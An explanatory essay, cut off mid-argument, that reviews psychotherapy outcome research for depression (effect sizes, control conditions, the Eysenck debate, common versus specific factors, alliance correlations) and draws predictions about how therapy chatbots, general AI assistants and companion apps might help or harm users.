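# What psychotherapy outcome research predicts about the benefits and harms of AI emotional support

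## How psychotherapy is tested, and what kinds of AI support there are

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological problems through conversation, usually in regular sessions with a trained therapist who works from a theory of what has gone wrong and what would help. Its forms vary widely. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), the most studied, is a structured treatment that uses exercises to work on unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. Non-directive supportive therapy consists of empathic listening without advice, exercises or other techniques. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to measure whether psychotherapy makes people better, and by how much. In the last few years, many people have also begun talking about their distress with chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language. Research on how this affects them is young, so the much older research on psychotherapy is a sensible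 place to look for predictions. Its results need careful reading because the same treatment can look strong or weak depending on what researchers compare it with.

### What a trial measures

The standard test of a psychotherapy is the randomised controlled trial. Researchers recruit people with a condition such as depression and score the severity of their symptoms with a questionnaire or an interview. They then randomly assign each person to the therapy or to a control group, and score everyone again when treatment ends. The control group is needed because depression often lifts without treatment. In a 2019 exchange over the value of psychotherapy, Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues cited an estimate that 23% of untreated cases remit within three months and 53% within a year. So if half of a therapist's depressed clients recover within a year, that alone is not evidence that the therapy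 helped.

Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers translate the results into a common unit, the effect size. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores at the end of treatment, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

effect size = (control group's average − therapy group's average) ÷ standard deviation of the two groups pooled

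Higher scores on a depression questionnaire mean worse symptoms, so researchers subtract the therapy group's average from the control group's. If the therapy group ends with an average of 10 points, the control group ends with 13, and the standard deviation is 6, the effect size is (13 − 10) / 6 = 0.5. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person is then better off than about 69% of the control group. With an effect size of 0.2, that figure is about 58%, and with 0.8 it is about 79%. Most depression studies report Hedges' *g*, which is the same quantity corrected for small samples.

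Researchers estimate a patient's chance of getting better, which an effect size does not give, by counting responders. These are usually the people whose symptom score has dropped by at least half. Suppose 40 out of 100 people respond in therapy and 20 out of 100 respond in the control group. Therapy has added 20 responders per 100 people, so five people have to be treated for one additional person to respond. This figure is called the number needed to treat, and lower is better.

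### Why the comparison group matters so much

People in a waiting-list control group get nothing until the trial ends. Usual care means whatever the local health service provides, which can be an occasional visit to a family doctor, antidepressants, or even therapy from someone else. An active control is another credible form of help or activity, such as a placebo pill with regular appointments.

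Pim Cuijpers, a psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, runs a database of depression trials that both admirers and critics of psychotherapy use. In *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024) used this database to examine each arm separately in 141 trials with a waiting list and 195 with usual care (three had both).

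| | Waiting-list trials | Usual-care trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Improvement in the therapy group | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Improvement in the control group | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Effect size at the end of treatment | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Responders in the therapy group | 42% | 36% |
| Responders in the control group | 16% | 19% |

(The first two rows use the spread of scores at the start of the trial and the third uses the spread at the end, so they do not subtract exactly.)

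People in therapy improved by about the same amount in both sets of trials, but in the control groups, people on a waiting list improved little more than half as much as people in usual care. The gap between 0.95 and 0.63 remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in the kind of therapy, the patients and the recruitment. They explain it by saying that people on a waiting list put off other attempts to change because treatment is coming. That is plausible, but these trials do not test it directly, and the response rates fit it less well than the average scores do, because they differ by only three percentage points between the control groups and by six between the therapy groups.

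The measured benefit of therapy is smaller still against active controls. *Different control conditions can produce different effect estimates in psychotherapy trials* (Michopoulos, Furukawa and colleagues, 2021) ranked control conditions across 123 trials of CBT for depression. Waiting lists were the weakest comparison, followed by no treatment, psychological placebos (sessions without the supposed active technique) and placebo pills. The odds of responding were about 2.7 times as high on a placebo pill as on a waiting list. *Transdiagnostic treatment of depression and anxiety*, a meta-analysis of therapies designed for both conditions, found a similar pattern. The effect was 0.79 against waiting lists, 0.44 against usual care, and 0.14 against other controls, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

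So "therapy has an effect of 0.8" is an incomplete sentence. It needs an "against what".

### Eysenck's doubt and the argument it started

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck surveyed the available reports on neurotic patients and concluded that they recovered about as often without psychotherapy as with it. The reports had no control groups, so he compared their recovery rates with outside estimates of how many such patients recover without psychotherapy. Eysenck also favoured behaviour therapy, a forerunner of CBT. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Is psychotherapy effective?* that he regarded it as effective and scientific, and the other therapies as neither.

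A convincing answer came 25 years later. Gene Glass had developed meta-analysis, which statistically combines many trials into one average effect, with larger trials counting for more. In 1977 he and Mary Lee Smith applied it to some 400 controlled studies of psychotherapy and found an effect size of 0.68, meaning the average treated patient was better off than 75% of untreated patients. Eysenck objected that the trials were too different to average, but most of the field considered the question settled.

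Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2018), in *Was Eysenck right after all?*, reopened the question for adult depression. Their raw average over 369 comparisons was 0.70, almost the same as the 1977 figure. They then dropped the waiting-list trials and kept only trials that met four standards: properly random assignment, concealment of upcoming assignments, assessors who did not know who had received therapy, and an analysis that included everyone originally assigned. Less than a quarter of the trials met all four. Last, they corrected for publication bias, the tendency of disappointing trials to go unpublished. Small trials should scatter evenly around the average, so when those with poor results were scarce, they estimated how many were missing, added them and recalculated the average. After these steps, the effect in Western countries fell from 0.63 to 0.31. The group's rough threshold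 for a difference that matters to depressed patients is 0.24. They concluded that Eysenck was "probably wrong" but that nobody could yet be certain.

Munder and colleagues reanalysed the same data and objected to nearly every step. They argued that Eysenck's claim was about therapy versus no treatment, so the right comparison is a waiting list. They argued against using usual care because in some trials it included supportive therapy from experienced clinicians. At least 61 of the 369 effects came from interventions that were not psychotherapy by any common definition, including a self-help book that participants read on their own. The quality screen had also excluded a well-known trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health while keeping trials that relied on one or two therapists. When they restricted the data to actual psychotherapy for adults with diagnosed depression, 71 comparisons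 remained. After correcting for publication bias, they found an effect of 0.75 against waiting lists, 0.43 against placebos and other controls, and 0.31 against usual care.

Cuijpers and colleagues replied that even if the waiting list is accepted as a comparison for the sake of argument, the effect drops from 0.89 to 0.62 in trials with low risk of bias, and to 0.50 after correction for publication bias. They also thought the comparison uninteresting, because a therapy that beats a waiting list but adds nothing to existing care has little value for public health. Munder (2019), in *Let's distinguish relative and absolute efficacy*, answered that the two sides were asking different questions, one about how therapy compares with the alternatives and the other about how it compares with nothing.

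That distinction resolves much of the disagreement. Munder's estimate against usual care and Cuijpers's fully adjusted estimate are both 0.31, although they come from different selections of trials. They still disagree about how far to discount weak trials, and Cuijpers has the better case. Particular quality ratings can be disputed, but the trials with the highest risk of bias in the 2018 data averaged 1.11, while those with the lowest averaged 0.46. The critics left quality out of their analysis and so took the inflated results at face value.

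Later work has narrowed the range of estimates but has not settled on one figure. In *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* (2023), Plessen, Karyotaki and colleagues ran every meta-analysis they considered defensible on 415 trials, for a total of 4,281. The average effect was 0.56, half of the results fell between 0.42 and 0.71, and 90% exceeded 0.24. This shows that the positive result does not depend on one analyst's choices, though the method counts weak and strong analyses equally. In January 2026, Cuijpers, Harrer and colleagues reported an effect of 0.77 across 387 trials in *Does baseline severity interact with the effects of psychotherapy for depression?* The effect was 0.58 in trials with low risk of bias, and between 0.38 and 0.65 depending on the correction for publication bias. Individual trials varied so much that the true effect in a new one could plausibly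 lie between −0.44 and 1.98. In September 2026, *How Effective is Psychotherapy for the Treatment of Depression?*, on the statistics blog Replication Index, estimated about 0.50 for Western trials, partly because it excluded the few negative results, which raises the average.

A reasonable working estimate of psychotherapy's effect size for depression is therefore about 0.3 compared with the care people already get, after all the corrections, and 0.5 to 0.75 compared with a waiting list.

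### How many people get better, and how many get worse

Averages of this size are compatible with a great many people getting little out of treatment. Cuijpers and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change, and deterioration*, converted 228 trials into proportions of patients. About two months after the start, 41% of people in therapy had responded, against 17% in usual care and 16% on waiting lists. The number needed to treat was 5.3 against usual care and 3.9 against a waiting list. (Subtracting the pooled percentages gives about 4 for both, probably because the published figures rest on comparisons within each trial.)

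Remission is a stricter standard than response. To count as no longer depressed, patients must score below 7 on the Hamilton scale, a clinician's rating of depression. About a third of therapy patients reached remission, compared with 7% to 13% of controls. Most people who receive therapy for depression do not respond within that period, and the same is true of several other disorders. *Absolute and relative outcomes of psychotherapies* (Cuijpers, 2024) reports response rates of 38% for panic disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, 32% for social anxiety and 24% for borderline personality disorder.

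Among people in therapy, 5% got worse, compared with 12% to 13% in the control groups. On average, therapy seems to prevent more worsening than it causes. But deterioration means worsening from any cause, so the 5% could include people whom the treatment itself made worse.

### What therapy is made of

Trials of whole treatments do not show which part of the treatment helped. Researchers distinguish common factors, which all psychotherapies share, from specific factors, which are techniques particular to one kind of therapy. Common factors include a good relationship, hope, and a believable explanation of the problem. For example, a woman with panic attacks no longer uses the underground. Her therapist listens, takes her seriously and explains why her heart races. These are common factors, and any competent therapist would do something similar. Then the therapist rides three stops with her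 and asks her to stay on the train until the fear subsides. This technique, called exposure, is a specific factor. A psychodynamic therapist would probably not use it, and would look instead for the roots of the fear in earlier relationships.

The most studied common factor is the therapeutic alliance, which is the emotional bond between client and therapist together with their agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks meant to achieve them. The alliance is weak if a client likes the therapist but thinks the exercises are pointless.

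The division matters when choosing a control group. A waiting list contains neither kind of ingredient. A psychological placebo offers attention, regular meetings and some expectation of improvement, so when a therapy beats it, we learn something about the therapy's techniques, or at least about how much more convincing the therapy was than the placebo. In the depression data, both Cuijpers and colleagues and Munder and colleagues found no significant difference in effect between types of therapy, one of the few points on which they agreed.

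### Four kinds of chatbot

People who talk to software about their troubles use products with quite different purposes.

Scripted therapy chatbots deliver treatment using text that their makers wrote in advance. The best-known is Woebot, launched in 2017, which classified what the user typed and selected the next passage of a prepared CBT dialogue. Such a program cannot give advice that nobody approved, but it also has limited ability to respond to anything the script doesn't cover.

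Generative therapy chatbots, such as Dartmouth College's Therabot, have the same purpose but run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text. Their developers train or instruct the model to act as a mental health treatment. Because the model writes each reply during the conversation, the conversation is far more flexible, but nobody has read the replies before the user sees them.

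General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also run on large language models, but companies build them to answer questions, write, program and carry out other tasks, and emotional support is only one of many uses. People who seek support from them usually come without a diagnosis or treatment plan, and often while using the assistant for something else.

The product of companion apps such as Replika is a friendship or romance with a character that remembers the user and is always available. The design doesn't require the relationship to end, whereas the therapies in the 2024 comparison of depression trials averaged about nine sessions.

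These categories overlap, since anyone can ask a general assistant to act as a therapist, and people confide in AI companions about depression. A product's purpose still affects what counts as success. Therapy succeeds when the client no longer needs it, but a companion company would have to count a user who no longer needed its product as a lost customer.

*A Scoping Review of Generative AI in Mental Health Support*, which covers research up to July 2025, puts the number of people who use large language models for mental health support in the millions and calls the practice a de facto public health intervention without regulation. That number is only a rough estimate, and it does not separate assistants from companions. The review found only 36 studies in which people seeking or receiving support used such a system. Half of these had about 42 participants or fewer, 26 had no control group,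 and 35 recruited people without a diagnosed mental disorder. Only 12 measured clinical outcomes. Depression often lifts without treatment, so an uncontrolled study in which users feel better after two months is very weak evidence that the system helped them.

The psychotherapy benchmarks do not apply directly to chatbots either. Cuijpers and colleagues excluded programs that involve no human contact, because earlier research had found them significantly less effective than other formats. Their estimate of 0.77 and its corrected versions therefore describe treatments that involve a person, even if only a coach who checks in by telephone. A chatbot that someone uses alone is closer to the programs they excluded. The right comparison also depends on the user. A waiting list is a tolerable comparison for someone who would otherwise get no help, but it overstates the chatbot's benefit for someone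 who would otherwise have called a friend or seen a therapist.

Predictions beyond that depend on which of three main readings of the psychotherapy evidence one accepts. If patients improve mostly because of their relationship with the therapist, the benefits of AI support depend heavily on whether people can form something like an alliance with a program. If patients improve because of the techniques, a program that delivers those techniques competently should help even users who feel no bond with it. The third reading starts from evidence that some patients get worse, sometimes because of well-meant help.

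## The case that the relationship does most of the healing

In 1936 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig observed that the psychotherapies then in use seemed to get similar results, and suggested that they worked through something they shared. *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy* (Giotakos, 2025) lists psychological interpretation, catharsis (the release of pent-up feeling) and the therapist's personality among the shared factors he proposed. Rosenzweig illustrated the similar results with the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who ends a race by announcing that "everybody has won, and all must have prizes". Psychologists still use the name "Dodo bird verdict" for the claim that all therapies work equally well.

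### The contextual model

Jerome Frank turned Rosenzweig's suggestion into a theory in *Persuasion and Healing* (1961). He thought every effective therapy had four elements: a working relationship between patient and therapist, a rationale that makes the treatment credible, structured procedures or rituals, and a setting that people associate with healing. The rationale did not have to be true if the patient could believe it.

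The best-developed modern version is the contextual model of Bruce Wampold, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. As Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) describe it in *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, and therapy then works through three pathways:

- The real relationship, meaning the personal connection between two people who are genuine with each other and see each other accurately. Wampold thinks that contact with a caring, empathic person heals in itself, especially for patients whose other relationships are poor.
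- Expectation. The patient gets an explanation of the problem and a way of dealing with it, and so has reason to hope.
- Healthy action. The techniques of the therapy get the patient to do something beneficial, such as seeing friends or thinking in more helpful ways.

When the woman with panic attacks rides three stops on the underground with her therapist, Wampold would say the ride helps because she trusts the therapist, has a believable reason to expect the fear to pass, and is doing something good for her. He would deny that it repairs a specific fault in her fear system, which is roughly what the inventors of exposure therapy believe. In his account, a different therapy should work about as well if she found it equally convincing and it also got her out of the house.

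"The relationship heals" is shorthand, and proponents of the view object when others take it literally. In *Expanding the Lens of Evidence-Based Practice in Psychotherapy*, Laska, Gurman and Wampold (2014) insist that a relationship with a therapist is not sufficient. They list five necessary ingredients: an emotionally charged bond, a setting in which the client can confide, a psychological explanation of the distress, the client's acceptance of that explanation as offering a way forward, and procedures that lead the client to do something helpful. They expect any therapy with all five to work. They also expect the quality of the relationship to predict who improves, some therapists to be consistently better than others, and genuine treatments to work better than sham ones that offer only support.

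### Similar results from different therapies

For depression, the evidence for the Dodo bird verdict is good. *Comparative Efficacy of Seven Psychotherapeutic Interventions for Patients with Depression* is a network meta-analysis of 198 studies and 15,118 patients, which combines direct comparisons between treatments with indirect ones through a shared control group. All seven therapies beat a waiting list, with effect sizes from 0.62 to 0.92, but they differed from one another by only 0.01 to 0.30. Laska and colleagues cite a similar result from routine care. In a large sample of therapists in England's National Health Service, clients did equally well with cognitive behavioural, person-centred and psychodynamic therapists, although the clients weren't randomly assigned.

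The evidence that therapies work equally well is weaker for other disorders. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers cite one analysis in which CBT beat psychodynamic therapy for social anxiety by 0.56, and another in which eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a trauma treatment, beat CBT by 0.43. They also note that if all therapies were equivalent, the results of trials comparing them should differ only by chance. In the eye movement analysis, about 75% of the variation between trials was due to something other than chance. In trials comparing CBT with supportive therapy for depression, the figure was 27%, and the difference between the two therapies was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

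Both camps can explain away results they dislike. Laska and colleagues object that when a favoured technique fails to outperform another treatment, its advocates often decide afterwards that the therapists delivered it badly. They cite a trial whose researchers removed one therapist's data because the therapist had not followed the protocol. But common-factors researchers count only "bona fide" therapies, those that their providers seriously intend to work, and they can decide afterwards that a treatment that did worse was not bona fide. The rule is reasonable if researchers apply it before they see the results.

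Even equal results would not prove that common factors are responsible. Two drugs can lower blood pressure by the same amount through different mechanisms, and the same could be true of two therapies for depression. Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers conclude that nobody yet knows whether therapies work through common factors, specific factors or both. A more direct test is to remove the supposedly active technique and see whether the treatment still works, but advocates of techniques dispute what these component studies show.

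### What an alliance correlation means for a client

The most cited evidence for the relationship view concerns the therapeutic alliance. Researchers usually measure it by asking clients how much they agree with statements such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on", and check whether those with higher scores improve more. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies of face-to-face therapy, part of a larger collection covering more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was .278 (95% confidence interval .256 to .299), and it was negative in only 2% of the studies.

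A correlation of 0 would mean that the alliance gives no information about a client's outcome, and a correlation of 1 would mean that it predicts the outcome perfectly. Suppose that alliance and outcome scores both follow a bell curve, and that a client's alliance is one standard deviation above average, which is stronger than about 84% of clients report. With a correlation of .278, our best guess is that she will finish 0.278 standard deviations better than average, ahead of about 61% of clients instead of 50%. On a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation of 6 points, that is a difference of about 1.7 points.

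If we divide clients into two halves by the strength of their alliance, about 59% of the stronger half and 41% of the weaker half will have a better-than-average outcome. Squaring the correlation shows that the alliance is associated with 7.7% of the variation in outcomes. The other 92% is associated with other factors, such as how ill the client was, other events in the client's life, and measurement error. A therapist who knew only the alliance score would often mispredict an individual client's outcome.

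Flückiger and colleagues also express the correlation as an effect size of 0.579. This can't be compared with the similar effect size of 0.63 that therapy achieves in trials against usual care. The 0.579 describes the difference in outcomes between clients with stronger and weaker alliances, all of whom were in therapy. No one assigned the alliances at random, so we can't tell from it whether the bond causes the improvement.

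Researchers have run the same kind of analysis for other parts of the relationship.

| What researchers rated | Studies or samples | Clients | Correlation with outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alliance | 295 | over 30,000 | .28 |
| Empathy | 82 | 6,138 | .28 |
| Genuineness | 21 | 1,192 | .23 |
| Real relationship | 17 | 1,502 | .37 |
| Client's expectation of improving | 81 | 12,722 | .18 |

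The empathy figure comes from Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*. For positive regard, meaning the therapist's warmth towards and appreciation of the client, summaries of the research give 0.28 across 64 studies. They are inconsistent about whether this is a correlation or an effect size. It is probably an effect size, in which case the correlation is only about .14. (Therapists' success in repairing a strained alliance also correlates with outcome, at about .30.)

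These figures can't simply be added together, because the questionnaires partly measure the same thing. A client who likes her therapist will probably rate him as empathic, genuine and warm, and may also expect more from the treatment. The ingredients may also depend on one another. An overview of expectation research from the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes an experiment with volunteers standing in for patients, in which high expectations led to better outcomes only when a warm and enthusiastic clinician explained the treatment.

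Some of the best experimental evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can vary a clinician's warmth while keeping the treatment the same. Wampold (2021), in *Healing in a Social Context*, describes a three-week trial with irritable bowel syndrome patients. One group received only usual care. The other two received sham acupuncture, with a device that seems to pierce the skin but does not. The acupuncturists were businesslike with one of these groups but began treatment of the other with a conversation of about 45 minutes, asking with interest about the patient's symptoms and understanding of the illness but giving no advice. Patients improved moderately or substantially in 3% of cases under usual care, 20% with the businesslike acupuncturists and 37% with the attentive ones.

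The same practitioners worked in both sham groups, so the extra 17 percentage points must come from how they behaved and how much time they gave. The trial can't separate warmth from time, and all its outcomes were patients' own reports. Another experiment that Wampold describes measured a physical reaction, which is harder to explain as politeness towards a nice clinician. A physician pricked participants' skin with histamine and then applied a cream with no active ingredient. The swelling went down fastest when the physician was both warm and visibly competent, and slowest when the physician was neither.

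### Therapists, professors and other helpers

If therapy works largely through personal influence, some therapists should be better at it than others. Wampold cites a reanalysis of a large trial in which psychiatrists talked supportively with depressed patients and gave them either an antidepressant or a placebo, without knowing which. The psychiatrist a patient saw accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 3% for whether the pill was real. *Understanding the role of emotion and expertise in psychotherapy* cites research on more than 6,000 psychotherapy clients in which 15% to 20% of therapists had consistently good outcomes, about as many had consistently poorer ones, and the remaining two-thirds had mixed results.

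According to Polipo, Springinsfeld and colleagues (2026), in *The specificity of psychotherapeutic competence*, therapists' effectiveness seems related to their interpersonal skill and willingness to question themselves, but seems unrelated to their theoretical school, profession or years of experience.

In a 1979 study, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley tested how much interpersonal skill could help people when the helper had no training in therapy. They recruited college students with general interpersonal difficulties. Some saw highly experienced therapists, and others saw college professors who had no training in therapy but were known for warmth, trustworthiness and interest in students. The students had two sessions a week for three to four months, and the professors could use whatever conversational methods they thought would help. Both groups improved significantly, and more than two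 control groups did, but the therapists' and professors' groups did not differ significantly from each other. Strupp and Hadley attributed the improvement to the "nonspecific factors inherent in any benign human relationship".

That conclusion is stronger than their data allow. Polipo and colleagues point out that studies of this kind have been too small to detect small or medium differences. A trial needs about 175 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.3, a typical gap between therapy and existing care after corrections. Strupp and Hadley also assumed, without measuring, that the professors had the same interpersonal skills as the therapists, which Strupp later regretted. The students' problems were relatively general, so the result provides little evidence about panic disorder or severe depression.

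Still, later studies found similar results. Burlingame and Barlow repeated the comparison in group therapy and again found no significant difference. *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome* reports that a 1979 review of over 40 studies concluded that helpers without graduate training in therapy did at least as well as professionals.

Anderson and colleagues then measured the skill that Strupp and Hadley had only assumed. They tested 56 doctoral students on abilities such as empathy, persuasiveness and responding to tension in a conversation, and selected 23 who scored high or low. Eleven were training in clinical psychology, and the other twelve, from fields such as biology, had no clinical training. Each saw clients for seven weekly sessions. Clients' outcomes and alliances depended on the helper's interpersonal skill, but not significantly on the helper's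 field. This study was also small, and it compared untrained helpers with clinical students who had completed only two years of their programme.

These professors are a useful precedent for general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are also well-informed conversation partners not trained mainly to provide therapy. However, the professors were people whom students had reason to trust, and they made time for the same student twice a week.

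### Supportive therapy, the nearest human counterpart

The empathic listening in non-directive supportive therapy resembles what many people get from a chatbot when they are upset, although general-purpose chatbots readily give advice that a non-directive therapist would withhold. Research on this therapy is the closest available measure of how much attentive conversation can help with depression.

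In 2012, Pim Cuijpers, Ellen Driessen and colleagues combined 31 studies of it in *The efficacy of non-directive supportive therapy for adult depression* (2012). Supportive therapy had an effect size of 0.58 against control groups, and other psychotherapies did better than it by 0.20. They used these results to estimate how much each kind of factor contributes to a patient's improvement:

| Source of improvement | How they estimated it | Share |
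| --- | --- | --- |
| Factors outside therapy | Improvement in control groups | 33.3% |
| Common factors | Supportive therapy's advantage over control groups | 49.6% |
| Specific factors | Other therapies' advantage over supportive therapy | 17.1% |

The percentages fit an improvement of about 0.39 in the control groups, since 0.39 + 0.58 + 0.20 = 1.17, and 0.58 is 49.6% of 1.17. They also resemble a widely reproduced pie chart from 1992, in which the psychologist Michael Lambert attributed 30% of change to common factors and 15% to techniques, but Lambert based those numbers on his impressions of the literature.

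Cuijpers and two other colleagues warned in their 2019 review that the true contributions cannot be estimated from the 2012 analysis or any other meta-analysis. Many of the trials in the 2012 analysis had a considerable risk of bias. The 0.20 gap also depended heavily on researcher allegiance, meaning which therapy the people running the trial believed in, and it disappeared once the analysis adjusted for this. The arithmetic also depends on two assumptions that Wampold and his colleagues reject: that supportive therapy consists only of common factors, and that any benefit beyond it comes from technique.

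They object that researchers often use supportive therapy as a control condition and design it to be weak. Laska and colleagues give the example of a trial for people traumatised by car accidents. Therapists in the supportive condition gave little advice and avoided encouraging driving. If a participant asked about travelling, they were to tell her to listen to her body. Most therapists would find it hard to work that way, and a client could reasonably wonder what the sessions were for. Such a treatment offers a sympathetic listener but hardly any explanation, hope or healthy action, so the contextual model's supporters expect it to work less well than a full therapy.

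*Non-directive supportive therapy for depression* (2024), a larger update, supports them. It covered 48 trials with 5,075 participants and found an effect size of 0.53 against control groups. Other therapies were better by 0.21 overall. In the 14 comparisons where supportive therapy was not the control condition, their advantage shrank to 0.05, with a confidence interval from 0.17 in their favour to 0.07 in favour of supportive therapy. If we put 0.53 and 0.05 into the 2012 calculation and keep 0.39 for the control groups, the share of specific factors falls from 17% to about 5%. I would not trust that number any more than the original, but it shows how much the split depends on whether researchers tested supportive therapy fairly.

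These results are uncertain because there are only fourteen comparisons, and because therapists who deliver supportive therapy as a serious treatment may add advice and explanations without reporting it. If so, the better results would come partly from the therapy having become more directive. For depression, sympathetic listening by a person probably helps about half a standard deviation more than the control conditions. It is unclear whether a structured therapy adds anything to supportive therapy that is done well.

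### What the view predicts for chatbots

The relationship view predicts that users who feel a stronger bond with a chatbot will improve more. If the bond works as it does with human therapists, the correlation should be near .28. Flückiger and colleagues found almost the same figure, .275, in 23 studies of internet-based psychotherapy, so the association does not seem to depend on meeting in person. Such a correlation among chatbot users would not be strong evidence for the relationship view, because people who credit techniques for the healing also expect a client to work harder at exercises suggested by someone she trusts.

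A sharper prediction is that a general assistant will do about as well as a therapy chatbot. Different therapies get similar results, and warm professors did about as well as therapists, so software built around a treatment manual should have little advantage over software that is equally warm and credible. This assumes that the assistant gives the user a believable account of the problem and gets her to do something about it, because the contextual model requires both. It also assumes that users expect the two products to help equally. If a program presented as treatment raises more hope than a general-purpose one, the relationship view could explain a small advantage for the therapy chatbot without crediting its techniques. A clear advantage over an assistant that users found equally understanding and credible would be strong evidence against the view.

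On the same model, a chatbot that only listens should do worse than one that also offers an explanation and a plan. Skilful phrasing should not be enough either. *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, 2023) examined 43 samples and found virtually no link between outcomes and the statements therapists use to reflect back what a client has said. Timing, delivery and adjustment to the client seem to matter more than the statements themselves. A chatbot can produce such statements endlessly, but this evidence suggests they would help only when they suited the moment.

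As with therapists, differences in interpersonal skill between AI models should matter more than which school of therapy their developers imitate. But a poor human therapist sees perhaps a few dozen clients at a time, while the same weaknesses in a widely used model would reach everyone who talks to it.

### Feeling understood and being understood

Researchers in the common-factors tradition agree that empathy matters, but this leaves open whether a client needs only to feel understood or needs another person to actually understand her. The distinction made little difference while all therapists were human, but it matters for chatbots.

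The first possibility has good support. Elliott and colleagues found that ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcomes better than tests of empathic accuracy, which measure whether the therapist has correctly identified what the client thinks or feels. Wampold and his co-author Zac Imel, quoted in *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions*, describe an effective therapist as one "who the client believes understands the client". If the client's belief is what counts, a chatbot that leaves people feeling understood meets the requirement, whether or not it understands them. Giotakos expects AI therapy to become more effective as developers build more of the common factors into it.

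The contextual model's first pathway, the real relationship, is harder for AI to satisfy. It requires both parties to be genuine and to perceive each other accurately. A user who thinks a companion app loves her may feel deeply understood, but she is probably misperceiving it. If she instead sees it accurately, as a text-generating program, she may find that there is nobody there to have a relationship with. Wampold and Anat Perry, who studies human and AI-simulated empathy, have discussed on his podcast how sounding empathic differs from being empathic and where a human relationship remains essential to therapy.

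The real relationship has the highest correlation in the table above (.37), but this doesn't settle whether the relationship has to be with a person, because every therapist in those studies was human. The studies can show that clients do better when the relationship seems more genuine, but not what would happen if it only seemed genuine.

If feeling understood is enough, chatbots could in principle help their users as much as therapists help their clients. If the understanding has to come from a person, chatbots should still help somewhat by raising hope and prompting healthy action, but less than a therapist would. The gap should be largest for people with few good relationships, because Wampold thinks human contact is most healing in itself for them. These same people have the most to gain from a companion app if feeling understood is enough.

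## The case that techniques do the work

On the specific-factors view, a psychological problem persists because an identifiable process keeps it going, and a treatment works if it changes that process. Without trust in the therapist, a client may refuse treatment, just as a patient who distrusts a surgeon may refuse an operation, but trust does not itself treat the problem. A client who does the right exercises should therefore improve even if she feels lukewarm about her therapist, and she should improve more than a client who adores her therapist but does nothing new.

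### How one technique is supposed to work

Behavioural activation is a simple treatment for depression. Depressed people tend to stop doing things because everything takes effort and they don't expect to enjoy any of it. Staying at home saves effort that day, but it also removes chances for something pleasant or satisfying to happen. Their mood drops further, and going out seems even harder. The therapist tries to break this loop by getting the client to do things without waiting until she feels like it.

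1. For a week, the client writes down what she does each hour and rates her mood.
2. She and the therapist look for patterns. Perhaps her mood is worst during evenings on the sofa and slightly better on the day she phoned her sister.
3. They pick a few activities that used to bring pleasure or a sense of achievement, and shrink them to a manageable size. "Start running again" becomes "walk to the end of the street on Tuesday at six".
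4. She does the activity at the agreed time, whatever her mood, and rates her mood again.
5. At the next session they go over what happened. If she skipped the walk, they work out what got in the way and change the task.

This is supposed to work because she experiences rewards again, which makes further activity seem worth the effort. *Different components of cognitive behavioral therapy affect specific cognitive mechanisms* (2024) tested part of this explanation in a series of randomised experiments with short versions of two techniques. A goal-setting exercise from behavioural activation made people less sensitive to effort when deciding how to act for a reward. An exercise in cognitive restructuring, which means questioning one's own gloomy interpretations, made people less inclined to blame themselves for everyday misfortunes. Neither exercise affected the outcome that the other one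 changed.

That pattern is hard to explain if both exercises worked only by raising hope or making people feel attended to. The experiments show that techniques can have different effects on people, which the view requires. But they measured choices and explanations, not recovery from depression, so they don't establish the whole view.

### When one therapy beats another

If techniques matter, the right one should sometimes win. In their 2019 review, Cuijpers and colleagues collected meta-analyses that compared a particular treatment with other therapies. Several found a difference:

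| Treatment | Condition | Comparisons | Result against other therapies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trauma-focused CBT | Post-traumatic stress disorder | 10 | 0.48 better |
| CBT | Eating disorders | 11 | 0.31 better |
| Problem-solving therapy | Depression | 12 | 0.18 better |
| CBT | Psychotic disorders | 22 | 0.16 better |
| Befriending | Psychotic disorders | 11 | 0.37 worse |

Befriending is friendly conversation about everyday subjects, with no attempt at treatment. It is probably the closest condition in the trial literature to a companion chatbot, and it did clearly worse than the alternatives. But researchers have mostly used it as a control, so supporters of the relationship view can raise the same objection to it that they raise to weak versions of supportive therapy.

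They can also point to researcher allegiance. Across 29 meta-analyses, the correlation between which therapy the researchers preferred and which did better was .26, about as strong as the link between alliance and outcome. This weakens the evidence in every row of the table, though it is less clear that it explains away every result. The results of the eating disorder trials varied only about as much as chance alone would produce. Cuijpers and colleagues also note that eye movement desensitisation beat CBT for trauma, which can't be explained by calling the losing therapy a sham, because both are established treatments.

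For depression the averages really are similar, but there are at least three ways to get similar averages from different causes.

The trials may be too small to detect a difference between therapies. A trial needs about 548 patients to detect an effect size of 0.24, the rough threshold for a difference that patients would care about. The 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy had an average of 52 patients, enough to detect only differences of 0.79 or more. The largest, with 178 patients, could reliably detect only differences of 0.42 or more. Pooling the trials helps, but once researchers discard those with a high risk of bias, too few patients remain to detect small differences.

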